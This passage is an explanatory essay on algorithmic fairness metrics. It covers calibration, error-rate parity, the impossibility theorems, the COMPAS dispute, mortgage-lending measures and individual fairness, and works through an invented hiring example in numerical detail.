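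Calibration matters most when a person reads the score and acts on it, as a doctor or judge does. In the expanded 2023 edition of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues report that among people in Broward County, Florida, with a COMPAS score of seven, about 55% of women reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. A judge who assumed that the score meant the same risk for both would be too harsh on women. The metric assumes that people with the same recorded risk should be treated alike, so it depends heavily on the records. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) links equal calibration to the belief that the data closely match the qualities that matter.

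Even with good records, a decision-maker can use calibrated scores to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores applicants only by postcode and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can refuse creditworthy Black applicants because they live in poorer areas. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. The invented employer could also give everyone in Group B the group's average score, 0.30. Since 30% of them are qualified, the scores would still be calibrated, and the employer would interview nobody from Group B.

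### Whether the records show what people are like

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces much of the disagreement over metrics to a belief that the data cannot confirm. It distinguishes a "construct space" of the qualities a decision-maker would like to judge, an "observed space" of measurements and a "decision space" of results. Since nobody can observe the constructs directly, any proof that a process is fair depends on assumptions about them.

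One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that measurement preserves the real differences between people almost exactly. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups are essentially alike in the construct space, so a gap between them in the data doesn't reflect a real difference. For the invented employer, the first assumption means that Group B really has 300 qualified applicants to Group A's 500. If the second is true and Group A's figure is right, the records miss about 200 qualified people in Group B, and the reassuring 80% for that group is an artefact of the undercount.

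Friedler and colleagues prove that equalising results across groups guarantees non-discrimination if the "we're all equal" assumption holds, meaning that the groups don't differ in ability. If they do differ, equalising results discriminates against the more able group, whose members get worse decisions than less able members of the other group. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the two assumptions to arrest records. Actual reoffending usually can't be measured, so the analyst has to assume how much the groups really differ.

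More evidence will not always settle which assumption to adopt, because "we're all equal" can also be a policy. A college may accept that applicants from poor schools know less mathematics and still decide that this shouldn't count against them. Both assumptions can also be false at once. In the earlier example of label bias, Group B had 400 qualified people, so the record of 300 was wrong, but the groups were not equal either, because Group A had 500.

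Believing that the gap is unjust is not always a reason to choose demographic parity either. If discrimination has held down a group's wages, its members may default on loans more often through no fault of their own. Approving their loan applications at the same rate as everyone else's would leave more of them with debts they can't pay, and cheaper loans or higher wages would help them more.

### What people deserve

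*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) connects the metrics to equality of opportunity, the ideal that people's prospects should depend on things they are responsible for and not on circumstances such as race or family background. In this framework, a person's advantage is the benefit they get minus the benefit they deserve. A system is fair if equally deserving people have the same chances of each level of advantage, whatever their circumstances. Different ways of defining the two benefits lead to different metrics.

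| Metric | Benefit deserved | Benefit received |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The decision |
| Equalised odds | The recorded outcome | The decision |
| Predictive parity | The prediction | The recorded outcome |

Equalised odds assumes that qualified applicants deserve an interview and unqualified applicants do not. In both groups, the system rejects 20% of qualified applicants and interviews 20% of unqualified ones, so it is fair by this metric. Demographic parity assumes that every applicant deserves an interview. By that metric the same system is unfair, because it rejects 50% of Group A and 62% of Group B.

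Heidari and colleagues offer cases where it makes sense to say that people deserve whatever a model predicts for them, odd as that sounds. For example, the law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, whether or not they crash. Their fullest example is an online course where students who fail the oral exam must wait a year to retake it. A model uses students' study habits to predict "pass" or "fail", which helps them decide when to take the exam. Students are responsible for how they have studied, and they benefit from passing the exam, not from the prediction itself. Students predicted to pass should therefore have the same chance of passing whatever their race.

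Heidari and colleagues also separate two views of effort. Suppose Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On the view they take from the philosopher John Rawls, Alice and Bob should have equal job prospects. On the "luck egalitarian" view, a person's effort is their rank among people in the same circumstances. Alice ranks first among the women and Ben first among the men, so they should have equal prospects. Heidari and colleagues place equalised odds and demographic parity under the Rawlsian view and predictive parity under the luck egalitarian one. The second match is only approximate, because "selected" covers the top 50% of Group A but only the top 38% of Group B, so people with the same prediction can differ in rank.

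Users can apply the framework to see what they accept by choosing a metric, but Heidari and colleagues leave it to domain experts and the people affected to decide which traits people should be held responsible for.

### Preserving or challenging inequality

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, sort metrics by how they treat inequality that existed before the model. HeiCAD, the AI centre of the university in Düsseldorf, describes their test as imagining a system that predicts every recorded outcome correctly. A metric is "bias preserving" if such a system always satisfies it and "bias transforming" if such a system can fail it.

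A perfect system for the invented employer would select all 500 qualified people in Group A, all 300 in Group B and nobody else. Both groups would have true positive rates and precision of 100% and false positive rates of zero, so the system would satisfy equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity. It would also satisfy calibration, so all four metrics count as bias preserving. Selection rates would be 50% and 30%, an impact ratio of 0.60, which is worse than the error-prone system's 0.76. The perfect system would therefore fail demographic parity, which makes that metric bias transforming. Conditional demographic parity is also bias transforming, unless the qualified share is the same in both groups at each level of the chosen factor.

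Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming metrics because they read EU non-discrimination law as aiming at substantive equality, which means levelling the playing field as well as treating people equally from now on. Many other writers reject demographic parity because a perfect predictor would violate it when base rates differ, which is the same property that makes it bias-transforming. The perfect-predictor test cannot settle this disagreement because it treats all differences in base rates alike, whatever their cause. A perfect breast cancer scan would flag far more women than men, and no one would want a metric that transformed that difference. The label "bias preserving" is a fair warning where there is reason to think that past discrimination shaped the outcomes, but it is misleading elsewhere.

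### Equality, the worst-off group and a minimum

All six metrics require equality between groups, but someone concerned about the disadvantaged group doesn't have to require it. Suppose the employer can choose among three new systems.

| System | Qualified people selected, Group A | Qualified people selected, Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 560 |
| 2 | 85% | 75% | 650 |
| 3 | 95% | 72% | 691 |

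Someone who wants equal rates picks System 1. Someone who wants the best result for the worse-off group, a rule known as max-min, picks System 2, because that group's rate is 75% there, compared with 70% and 72% under the other systems. All three systems meet a guaranteed minimum of, say, 70%, so under that rule the employer may choose System 3, which finds the most qualified people.

Heidari and colleagues give the main argument for max-min, known as the levelling-down objection. Moving from System 2 to System 1 equalises the rates by making both groups worse off, and members of the disadvantaged group may care more about their own chances than about the gap. A minimum addresses yet another grievance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses both comparative and non-comparative complaints. A minimum answers non-comparative complaints, such as "nobody should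 be treated this badly", but not comparative ones, such as "they get more than we do". Anyone who sets a minimum also has to justify its level, here 70%.

Levelling down is a weaker objection when people compete for a fixed number of places. If the employer hires 100 people at random from the qualified people on its shortlist, Group B can expect about 38 of the jobs under System 1, 35 under System 2 and 31 under System 3. Measured in jobs, System 1 is best for the worse-off group. The objection still applies in full to a medical test that everyone can have.

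### When groups differ in how their risk is spread

Corbett-Davies and colleagues think that comparing error rates is usually the wrong way to look for unfairness. Their main example is a blood test for diabetes, which takes time and causes some discomfort but can lead to early treatment. If the benefit of early treatment is 50 times the burden of the test, anyone whose risk is at least 1 in 50, or 2%, should take it. Doctors who apply that rule do the best they can for each patient, regardless of race.

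In an analysis of survey data on about 15,000 American adults, 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans met the threshold for diabetes screening, a 1.5% risk that other researchers had drawn from official recommendations. These unequal screening rates violate demographic parity. Among people without diabetes, the rates are 79% and 67%, so false positive rates are unequal too. Screening 75% of each group would mean raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at real risk would then miss the test, and some white Americans would take one they don't need.

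The general problem is called infra-marginality. Whether everyone faces the same standard depends on the people just above and just below the threshold. Error rates also depend on how each group's risk is distributed, because they average over everyone, including people far from the threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the best threshold rule violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

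A tool can equalize false positive rates between groups by making worse predictions. Using Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel set a detention threshold of 25% risk of violent reoffending, then deliberately made Black defendants' scores less informative by averaging low-risk and high-risk people together. Before this change, a Black defendant who would reoffend had a 76% chance of scoring higher than one who would not. False positive rates became equal only when that chance had fallen to 57%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

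The replies accept the statistics more than the conclusion. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) agrees that equality at one threshold can disappear at another, and proposes a stronger condition on the scores that makes equality independent of the threshold. For diabetes, this condition would hide a real difference in risk between groups, so it makes sense only where people have reason to doubt the difference. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far a system departs from a single threshold applied to true probabilities, so a user can weigh that departure against a gap between groups instead of ruling either out.

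The choice of example also matters. Testing one patient's blood doesn't stop another patient from being tested, but interviews are scarce, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that scarcity, effects on third parties and unequal costs can justify different thresholds. They also warn that label bias can corrupt the risk estimates. The 2023 edition uses college admissions as its example of scarce places, and argues that popular fairness criteria typically produce a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could get by pursuing diversity and preparation directly. That comparison assumes the college may pursue diversity directly, and the edition notes that in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race.

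### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a more radical objection. He argues that if a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* describes such a predictor. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes at random into Room A or Room B. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other predictor could expect to do as well. The example also assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

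| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 of 20 | 6 + 4 = 10 of 20 |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| Precision | 9 ÷ 12 = 75% | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |

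Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity all fail, even though the base rates are equal. Of the eleven criteria Hedden examines, only calibration holds. The reason is again infra-marginality. Room A's coins are mostly clear cases and Room B's are close calls, so the predictor makes more mistakes about Room B.

Even if Hedden is right, an unequal error rate can still be evidence of unfairness, and calibration is probably not enough to make a predictor fair. The argument is mainly about predictions, and a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision. The remedy may then be a different threshold or a change in social conditions rather than a new model.

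In a reply that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, Hedden's critics accept that the criteria are not necessary for every automated decision system. They argue that his reasoning doesn't apply to most systems in use today, and that the criteria are still relevant and might be necessary for some of the most common ones.

Each coin is labelled with its true chance of heads, so the predictor knows as much about Room B as about Room A. Employers have no such labels for applicants, and this difference seems especially important. If a firm developed its aptitude test on staff from Group A, the test may separate strong from weak candidates well in that group and poorly in Group B. Group B's scores would bunch in the middle, like Room B's coins, and qualified people in Group B would be rejected more often, even if the scores were calibrated. The unequal error rate would then be a sign of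 a fault that the employer could fix with a better test, and the coin example gives no reason to ignore it.

### The fairness tree

Selection aids turn these arguments into a series of questions. The best known is the fairness tree that comes with Aequitas. In their chapter, Rodolfa and colleagues say the tree can structure the discussion, but they don't claim that it gives the one right answer.

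| Choice | Where it leads | The value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Representation or errors? | Representation leads to selection rates, errors to the choices below | Whether a group is owed a share whatever the recorded outcomes |
| Punitive or assistive? | Punitive leads to false positives, assistive to false negatives | Which mistake is the worse wrong |
| If assistive, can the programme reach most people in need? | If not, compare true positive rates | What counts as a fair division of too little help |
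| Otherwise, among whom should errors be equal? | The whole group, the people who got a particular decision, or the people with a particular true outcome | Whose complaint should count |

An interview is a benefit, so the invented employer would normally take the assistive branch. Its shortlist of 880 is longer than the list of 800 qualified people, so shortage is not the issue. The employer must then choose whether to compare the rate of missed candidates, meaning qualified people the system rejects, across each whole group, among rejected applicants or among qualified applicants. Across each whole group, the system misses 100 of 1,000 people (10%) in Group A and 60 of 1,000 (6%) in Group B. Among rejected applicants, 20% of Group A's and about 10% of Group B's were qualified. Among qualified applicants, the system misses 20% in both groups. Group A is disadvantaged on the first two comparisons,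 and neither group is on the third. If the employer had chosen representation at the start, the disadvantaged group would be B.

The tree also relies on the records. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that if nobody can reliably measure how many people are innocent, it may be better to divide wrongful convictions by the size of the whole group than by that number. This removes the doubtful number from the denominator, but counting wrongful convictions still requires knowing who was innocent.

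One rule of thumb for programmes that want to close historical gaps is to make true positive rates proportional to base rates, so that the group with more need gets a better chance of help. In hiring, where the base rate is the share of a group that is qualified, the same rule would widen gaps by favouring the group with more qualified people. If 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B were qualified, a qualified person in Group A would be about 1.7 times as likely to be selected as one in Group B.

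Other guides start earlier or involve more people. The *Fairness Handbook* from openresearch.amsterdam has teams work out which groups the system might harm, and how, before they use a fairness tree. In *What is the Fairness Tree?*, Cheng presents a pilot version from Carnegie Mellon University that is also meant for community members the tool will affect. Users of this version who can't answer a question are told to follow both branches and then pick the definition they prefer.

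Rodolfa and colleagues find that people struggle to agree on a metric in the abstract, and recommend showing them preliminary results. This helps a rejected applicant or a councillor see what is at stake. But it also lets a supplier that has seen all four of the employer's results choose the metric that shows no gap and justify the choice afterwards. A client can make that harder by having the people affected answer the tree's questions in writing, using figures from an invented case, before anyone calculates the real results.

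## What to do when the metrics disagree

The hypothetical employer's system has equal error rates for the two groups but unequal precision and selection rates. A different model or cut-off could change which of these measures are unequal, but no realistic system can equalize them all as long as 50% of Group A and only 30% of Group B are qualified.

### The arithmetic of the conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the formula that ties the metrics together. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The system selects (true positive rate × p × N) qualified people and (false positive rate × (1 − p) × N) unqualified ones. The second number divided by the first equals (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Rearranging gives:

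false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

For Group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for Group B it is 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.8 ≈ 0.20.

Suppose a better model gave Group B the same precision and true positive rate as Group A, 80% for each. The last two factors would then match, but the first would still be 1 for Group A and 0.43 for Group B. Group B's false positive rate would have to be 8.6%, so an unqualified applicant from Group A would be more than twice as likely to get an interview as one from Group B.

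The result is usually stated with two exceptions: equal base rates and a perfect predictor. Strictly, a system that never selects an unqualified person is also an exception, even if it misses many qualified ones, because its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. A system that selects only unqualified people is another exception, though it would be useless.

Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a simpler reason. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap in selection rates (the employer's 12 points) equals the difference between the true and false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the groups' base rates. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the system selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery would. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity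 and Equalized-Odds*, therefore urges people to compare base rates before they demand equal selection rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) recounts earlier research showing that any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ.

### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores, which applies before anyone sets a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

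- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of qualified people, which is 500 in Group A and 300 in Group B. Let x be the average score of unqualified people and y the average score of qualified people, where both averages are the same in the two groups. Then 500x + 500y = 500 and 700x + 300y = 300. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every unqualified person scores 0 and every qualified person scores 1.

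The employer's calibrated scores must therefore break at least one of the other two conditions, and they break both. Qualified applicants average 0.68 in Group A and 0.59 in Group B, and unqualified applicants average 0.32 and 0.18. Yet the cut-off of 0.35 produces decisions with identical error rates in both groups. This is possible because the averages depend on every score, while the error rates depend only on which side of the cut-off people fall. When someone says that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible, it helps to ask whether they mean scores or decisions.

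The two theorems also have different exceptions. Suppose a system selected 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else. Chouldechova's three quantities would all be equal across groups. But 17% of Group A's rejected applicants would be qualified, compared with 8% of Group B's, so the system would fail calibration, which covers rejected people as well. Kleinberg and colleagues also stress that their theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a panel of recruiters would not avoid it.

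### Three cut-offs for Group B

Suppose a finer score ranks applicants within each band of the earlier score table, so the employer can move Group B's cut-off freely without changing Group A's. The employer would then need a different shortlist to satisfy each criterion.

| Group B | Equal error rates | Equal precision | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 240 | 160 | 270 |
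| Unqualified people selected | 140 | 40 | 230 |
| True positive rate (Group A: 80%) | 80% | 53% | 90% |
| False positive rate (Group A: 20%) | 20% | 6% | 33% |
| Precision (Group A: 80%) | 63% | 80% | 54% |
| Selection rate (Group A: 50%) | 38% | 20% | 50% |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The employer's present system is in the first column. The next table shows who would gain and who would lose if the employer switched to one of the other systems, assuming that it fills 100 jobs at random from the qualified people on its shortlist.

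| | Move to equal precision | Move to equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in Group B | 80 lose an interview | 30 gain an interview |
| Unqualified people in Group B | 100 lose an interview | 90 gain an interview |
| Group A | Its expected jobs rise from about 63 to 71 | Its expected jobs fall from about 63 to 60 |
| Interviewers | 180 fewer interviews | 120 more interviews, 90 of them with unqualified people |

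Equal precision sounds like holding everyone to the same standard, but here it would cost a third of Group B's successful qualified applicants their interviews. Equal selection rates would help 30 qualified people at the price of 90 unproductive interviews, which might be cheap for a phone call and expensive for a day of tests. (US law bars employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, so the columns show what each criterion demands, not what every employer may do.)

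### The COMPAS dispute

The same conflict lay behind the 2016 argument over COMPAS, Northpointe's score for predicting reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters got the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. They counted scores of 5 to 10 as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

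| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but scored as higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but scored as low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk people who reoffended (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. The company based its case on precision, which was similar for both groups and, if anything, slightly higher for Black defendants. ProPublica had published those figures itself. Both sides used the same counts, but ProPublica calculated the share of people who did not reoffend whom the score had wrongly flagged, while Northpointe calculated the share of flagged people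 who reoffended.

Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2018), in *How to (partially) evaluate automated decision systems*, reply that ProPublica partly avoided this problem, because each error rate already accounts for how many people in the group reoffended. Barenstein (2019) made a more damaging criticism in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica had kept people who reoffended even if they were scored too late for a full two years of follow-up. This inflated the reoffending rates and precision but had little effect on the error rates, so the central disagreement remained.

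Chouldechova calculated that lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to the white rate, while keeping precision equal, would make the score miss about 70% of Black defendants who reoffended, up from 28%. Giving Black defendants the same false positive and false negative rates as white defendants would instead raise their precision to about 70%, compared with 59% for white defendants. White defendants could then object that those labelled higher risk were less likely to reoffend than Black defendants with the same label.

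### What the theorems leave open

Northpointe's defence is weaker than it may seem. With base rates of 51% and 39%, equal precision forces some gap in error rates, but not one of 21 points. If COMPAS had reached 80% precision and an 80% true positive rate for both groups, the formula would give false positive rates of 21% and 13%, a gap of 8 points. Most of the observed gap therefore also depended on how poorly the score predicted.

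The theorems assume that the recorded outcomes, and therefore the base rates, are correct. For COMPAS, the recorded outcomes are arrests, and Chouldechova notes that US police were clearing only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Uneven policing could therefore account for part of the difference between the 51% and 39% base rates.

These results support the common summary that "fairness is impossible" only if fairness requires all the conflicting equalities at once. If it requires only calibration, or only equal true positive rates, the results don't rule it out. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend a metric, and their proof gives no reason to prefer one.

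### Six definitions in the US mortgage market

Mortgage lending offers a larger test of how much the choice matters in practice. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, applied six definitions of fairness to US home loans. The data covered 211.8 million applications from 2004 to 2023 and included repayment records for 39.3 million loans made up to 2021. The paper counted a borrower as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind within two years.

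To get round the selective labels problem, the researchers looked for people who had sent nearly identical applications to several lenders. If one lender approved someone and another refused them, that person was presumably close to the borderline.

| Definition | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Denial rates | Lenders denied Black applicants more often than white ones in every state |
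| Predictive parity | Default rates among borrowers | 8.3% of Black borrowers defaulted, compared with 2.3% of white borrowers |
| Marginal outcome test | Default rates among borderline borrowers | Black borrowers defaulted more often, which suggests slightly lower standards for them |
| Equalised odds | Approvals among people with several applications, by whether they later defaulted | Among those who did not default, Black applicants were 6 points less likely to have every application approved; among those who did, there was little difference |
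| Conditional statistical parity | Denial rates among applicants with similar finances | Lenders denied Black applicants more often, but the gap varied more than sixfold with the method and the factors held constant |
| Representativeness | A group's share of approvals and its share of the lowest-risk applicants | Black applicants were slightly over-represented among approvals |

A campaigner could cite the first row and a bank the third, both from the same paper. People can even disagree about which group a gap disadvantages. Elzayn and colleagues count the higher default rate as a worse outcome for Black borrowers, who can lose their homes. A critic could read it as leniency, since lenders approved riskier loans.

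The definitions also ranked states differently. States with large gaps in denials tended to have large gaps in defaults too, but tended to look better for Black applicants on the marginal outcome test and representativeness. No state was among the ten best on all six measures. However, Missouri did worse than ten other states on every measure, so a regulator could reasonably start there without first choosing a definition.

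The researchers also found that a lender who judged everyone by default risk alone, with one cut-off, would pass the marginal outcome test but generally fail the other five definitions. Failing one of those five therefore does not prove that a lender discriminated. Actual lending failed the marginal outcome test, so it didn't fit this pattern. Lenders may have underestimated Black applicants' risk or considered things other than risk. The researchers reach no overall verdict on whether lenders' decisions were unfair.

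Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the samples. Denial rates cover nearly all applicants, while two of the definitions cover only people with several matching applications, who may be unusual. The Philadelphia Fed cautions that its repayment data, which come from the largest loan servicers, may not represent the whole market. It also cautions that the measures leave out loan prices and people who were discouraged from applying.

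### Accepting approximate equality

Both theorems concern exact equality, which few people demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small differences between groups in false positive rates, false negative rates and precision. They found many models that satisfied all three limits, even when base rates differed moderately, and experiments on five real datasets supported this. Near-equality was often easier when there were few places to fill. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that approximate fairness also requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but how near depends on the size of the differences allowed, which in their proof can be arbitrarily small.

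A tolerance of five points is too strict for the invented employer, because if Group A's figures stay the same, no set of decisions about Group B brings all three metrics within five points. A tolerance of seven points is arithmetically possible, but only with a model that predicts better for Group B than the current one.

Moving Group B's cut-off on the existing scores can bring the two groups within 11 points of each other on all three metrics. The employer would shortlist 300 people from Group B, 208 of them qualified, giving a true positive rate and precision of 69% and a false positive rate of 13%. Group B would be worse off than with exact equality on two metrics, because 32 of its qualified people would lose the interviews they get now and the impact ratio would fall from 0.76 to 0.60.

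Deciding how large a difference to accept is also a value judgement. Bell and colleagues suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 points in false positive rates may be satisfactory, depending on the use. In a court that jails everyone it flags, a 10-point gap means that for every 1,000 people in each group who would not have reoffended, 100 more are wrongly jailed in one group than in the other.

### Gathering better data

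More accurate predictions reduce the conflict between metrics. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows by how much for scores that are calibrated across the whole population. It takes a weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and differences in the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, with weights that reflect how many people each affects. This sum always equals the model's mean squared error (the average squared difference between a score and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0) times a measure of how differently the groups are spread across the outcomes.

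The employer's mean squared error is 0.142. Group A supplies 62.5% of the qualified applicants and 41.7% of the unqualified ones, a difference of 0.208. The total is 0.142 × 0.208, or about 0.030. Since the scores are calibrated in each group, all of it takes the form of higher average scores for Group A. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one form to another, while halving the error would halve the total. (Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in this sum, so a small total doesn't guarantee that each gap is small.)

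This is a strong argument for spending money on a better aptitude test before arguing about cut-offs, but only if the outcome is worth predicting. If supervisors underrate Group B, a more accurate model will reproduce their ratings more closely.

Equalizing the base rates in a dataset does not necessarily improve the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual metrics then showed parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they measured it with data from audit studies. In such studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group.

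### Asking the people affected

When several metrics could apply, Bell and colleagues want developers to talk with the people the system affects. Those people know how a mistake harms them, which a confusion matrix doesn't record. That harm is relevant to choosing a metric because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues, the right metric depends on the consequences of a decision.

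Consultation can rule out a metric that nobody affected cares about, but it won't necessarily produce agreement, because qualified applicants in Group B do best with equal selection rates and those in Group A do best with equal precision. Somebody also has to decide whom to consult and how much each view counts, and future applicants are hard to consult. People may also oppose the whole project, as a council representing welfare recipients did when Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud.

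### Changing the decision or the institution

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, gives that kind of objection a theoretical basis in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022). He argues that the dilemma looks inescapable because analysts examine a single decision and treat everything around it as fixed. He proposes that reformers reduce both the inequalities that make the groups differ and the harm done to people who receive an unfavorable decision. For example, a court could jail fewer people before trial instead of looking for a fairer score to decide whom to jail.

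The first reform changes the base rates. If the invented employer opened its apprenticeship to Group B and the qualified shares became equal, the conflict between the metrics would disappear. The second reform leaves the conflict in place but changes its consequences. If the employer interviewed all 2,000 applicants, precision would still be unequal, at 50% and 30%, but every qualified applicant would get an interview.

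Green's approach is most persuasive where the harm is a policy choice, as with pre-trial detention. It helps less where the benefit being allocated is scarce. If the employer interviews everyone, the conflict moves to the job offers, because there are still only 100 jobs. The approach also requires powers that the person running the toolkit seldom has. An analyst can report that the apprenticeship explains much of the gap, but only the employer's managers can open it. Even then, it may take years to change who is qualified, and the employer still needs a cut-off for this year's applicants.

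## Testing whether similar people are treated alike

A rejected applicant may care less about her group's selection rate than about someone with a similar record who got an interview. Group metrics can't reveal this difference in treatment because they average over everyone in a group. Individual fairness metrics compare a person with similar applicants or with a hypothetical version of the same person.

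### Similar people, similar chances

The standard definition comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. It starts with a distance between every two people, from 0 if they are alike for the purpose at hand to 1 if they are as different as possible. The system gives each person a probability of each outcome, and the condition is:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between persons x and y, M(x) and M(y) are their probabilities, and D measures how far those probabilities differ. For a yes-or-no decision, D is the difference between their chances of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has an 80% chance of an interview, the other must have at least a 70% chance.

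This rules out most ordinary cut-offs. The invented employer always interviews a person who scores just above the cut-off and never interviews one who scores just below it, so D is 1 for two people who are almost identical. To comply, the employer would have to use a lottery near the cut-off, in which the chance of an interview rises gradually with the score.

The result of the test depends largely on how the distance between two people is defined. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) defines a distance for hiring from features such as job experience, dividing the difference between two people by the largest difference in the data. Suppose Carl in Group A and Dora in Group B both have eight years' experience, but only Carl holds the trade certificate. Measured by experience alone, the distance between them is 0, so they must have the same chance of an interview. If the distance is the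 average of the differences in experience and certificate, it is 0.5, so their chances may differ by up to 50 percentage points. If the employer interviews 70% of certificate holders and 20% of everyone else, and those rates are Carl's and Dora's chances, the 50-point difference fails the test under the first measure and just passes under the second.

If the employer offered its apprenticeship mostly to Group A, choosing the second measure means treating the resulting difference between Carl and Dora as relevant. Users must make that moral judgement themselves, because the formula only applies it.

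Dwork and colleagues show that their condition guarantees nearly equal selection rates only if the groups are close together. The distance between groups is how far people would have to move, on average, for one group's profile to match the other's. With 600 certificate holders in Group A and 360 in Group B, 240 of every 1,000 people would have to move a distance of 0.5, which averages 0.12 per person. If experience is spread equally in both groups, the second measure therefore permits a gap of up to 12 points, which is the same as the employer's gap.

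Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the distance measure is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and say a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. That seems wise, since an employer that writes its own measure can excuse almost any difference in treatment. They also note that a system that gives everyone the same chances always meets the condition, even if it rejects everybody.

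### The consistency score

Few organisations have an agreed way to measure the distance between people, so some toolkits, including AI Fairness 360, offer a shortcut that Richard Zemel and colleagues introduced in 2013. For each person, the software finds a set number of "nearest neighbours", the people with the most similar data. It then takes the difference between the person's decision (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the neighbours' average decision. The consistency score is 1 minus the average of these differences.

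Here are six applicants with the same test result:

| Group | Test score | Distance from the office | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1 km | Interview |
| A | 70 | 2 km | Interview |
| A | 70 | 3 km | Interview |
| B | 70 | 21 km | Reject |
| B | 70 | 22 km | Reject |
| B | 70 | 23 km | Reject |

If the software uses test score and distance to compare each applicant with two neighbours, both neighbours always come from the applicant's own group and have the same decision. Every difference is 0, so the system's score is a perfect 1.0, even though it rejects everyone in Group B. With five neighbours, every difference is 0.6 and the system's score drops to 0.4. A system that rejected all six applicants would score 1.0 with any number of neighbours.

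The score can find erratic decisions, such as rejecting one applicant when twenty near-identical applicants got interviews. But it measures similarity using whatever columns the data contain. Here those include distance from the office, though nobody has argued that living nearby makes a person better qualified.

### Changing the record or changing the person

Another approach, the attribute-flip test, compares each applicant with themselves. The analyst changes the recorded group from B to A, keeps the rest of the file the same and runs the model again. A model that doesn't use the group column as an input passes automatically.

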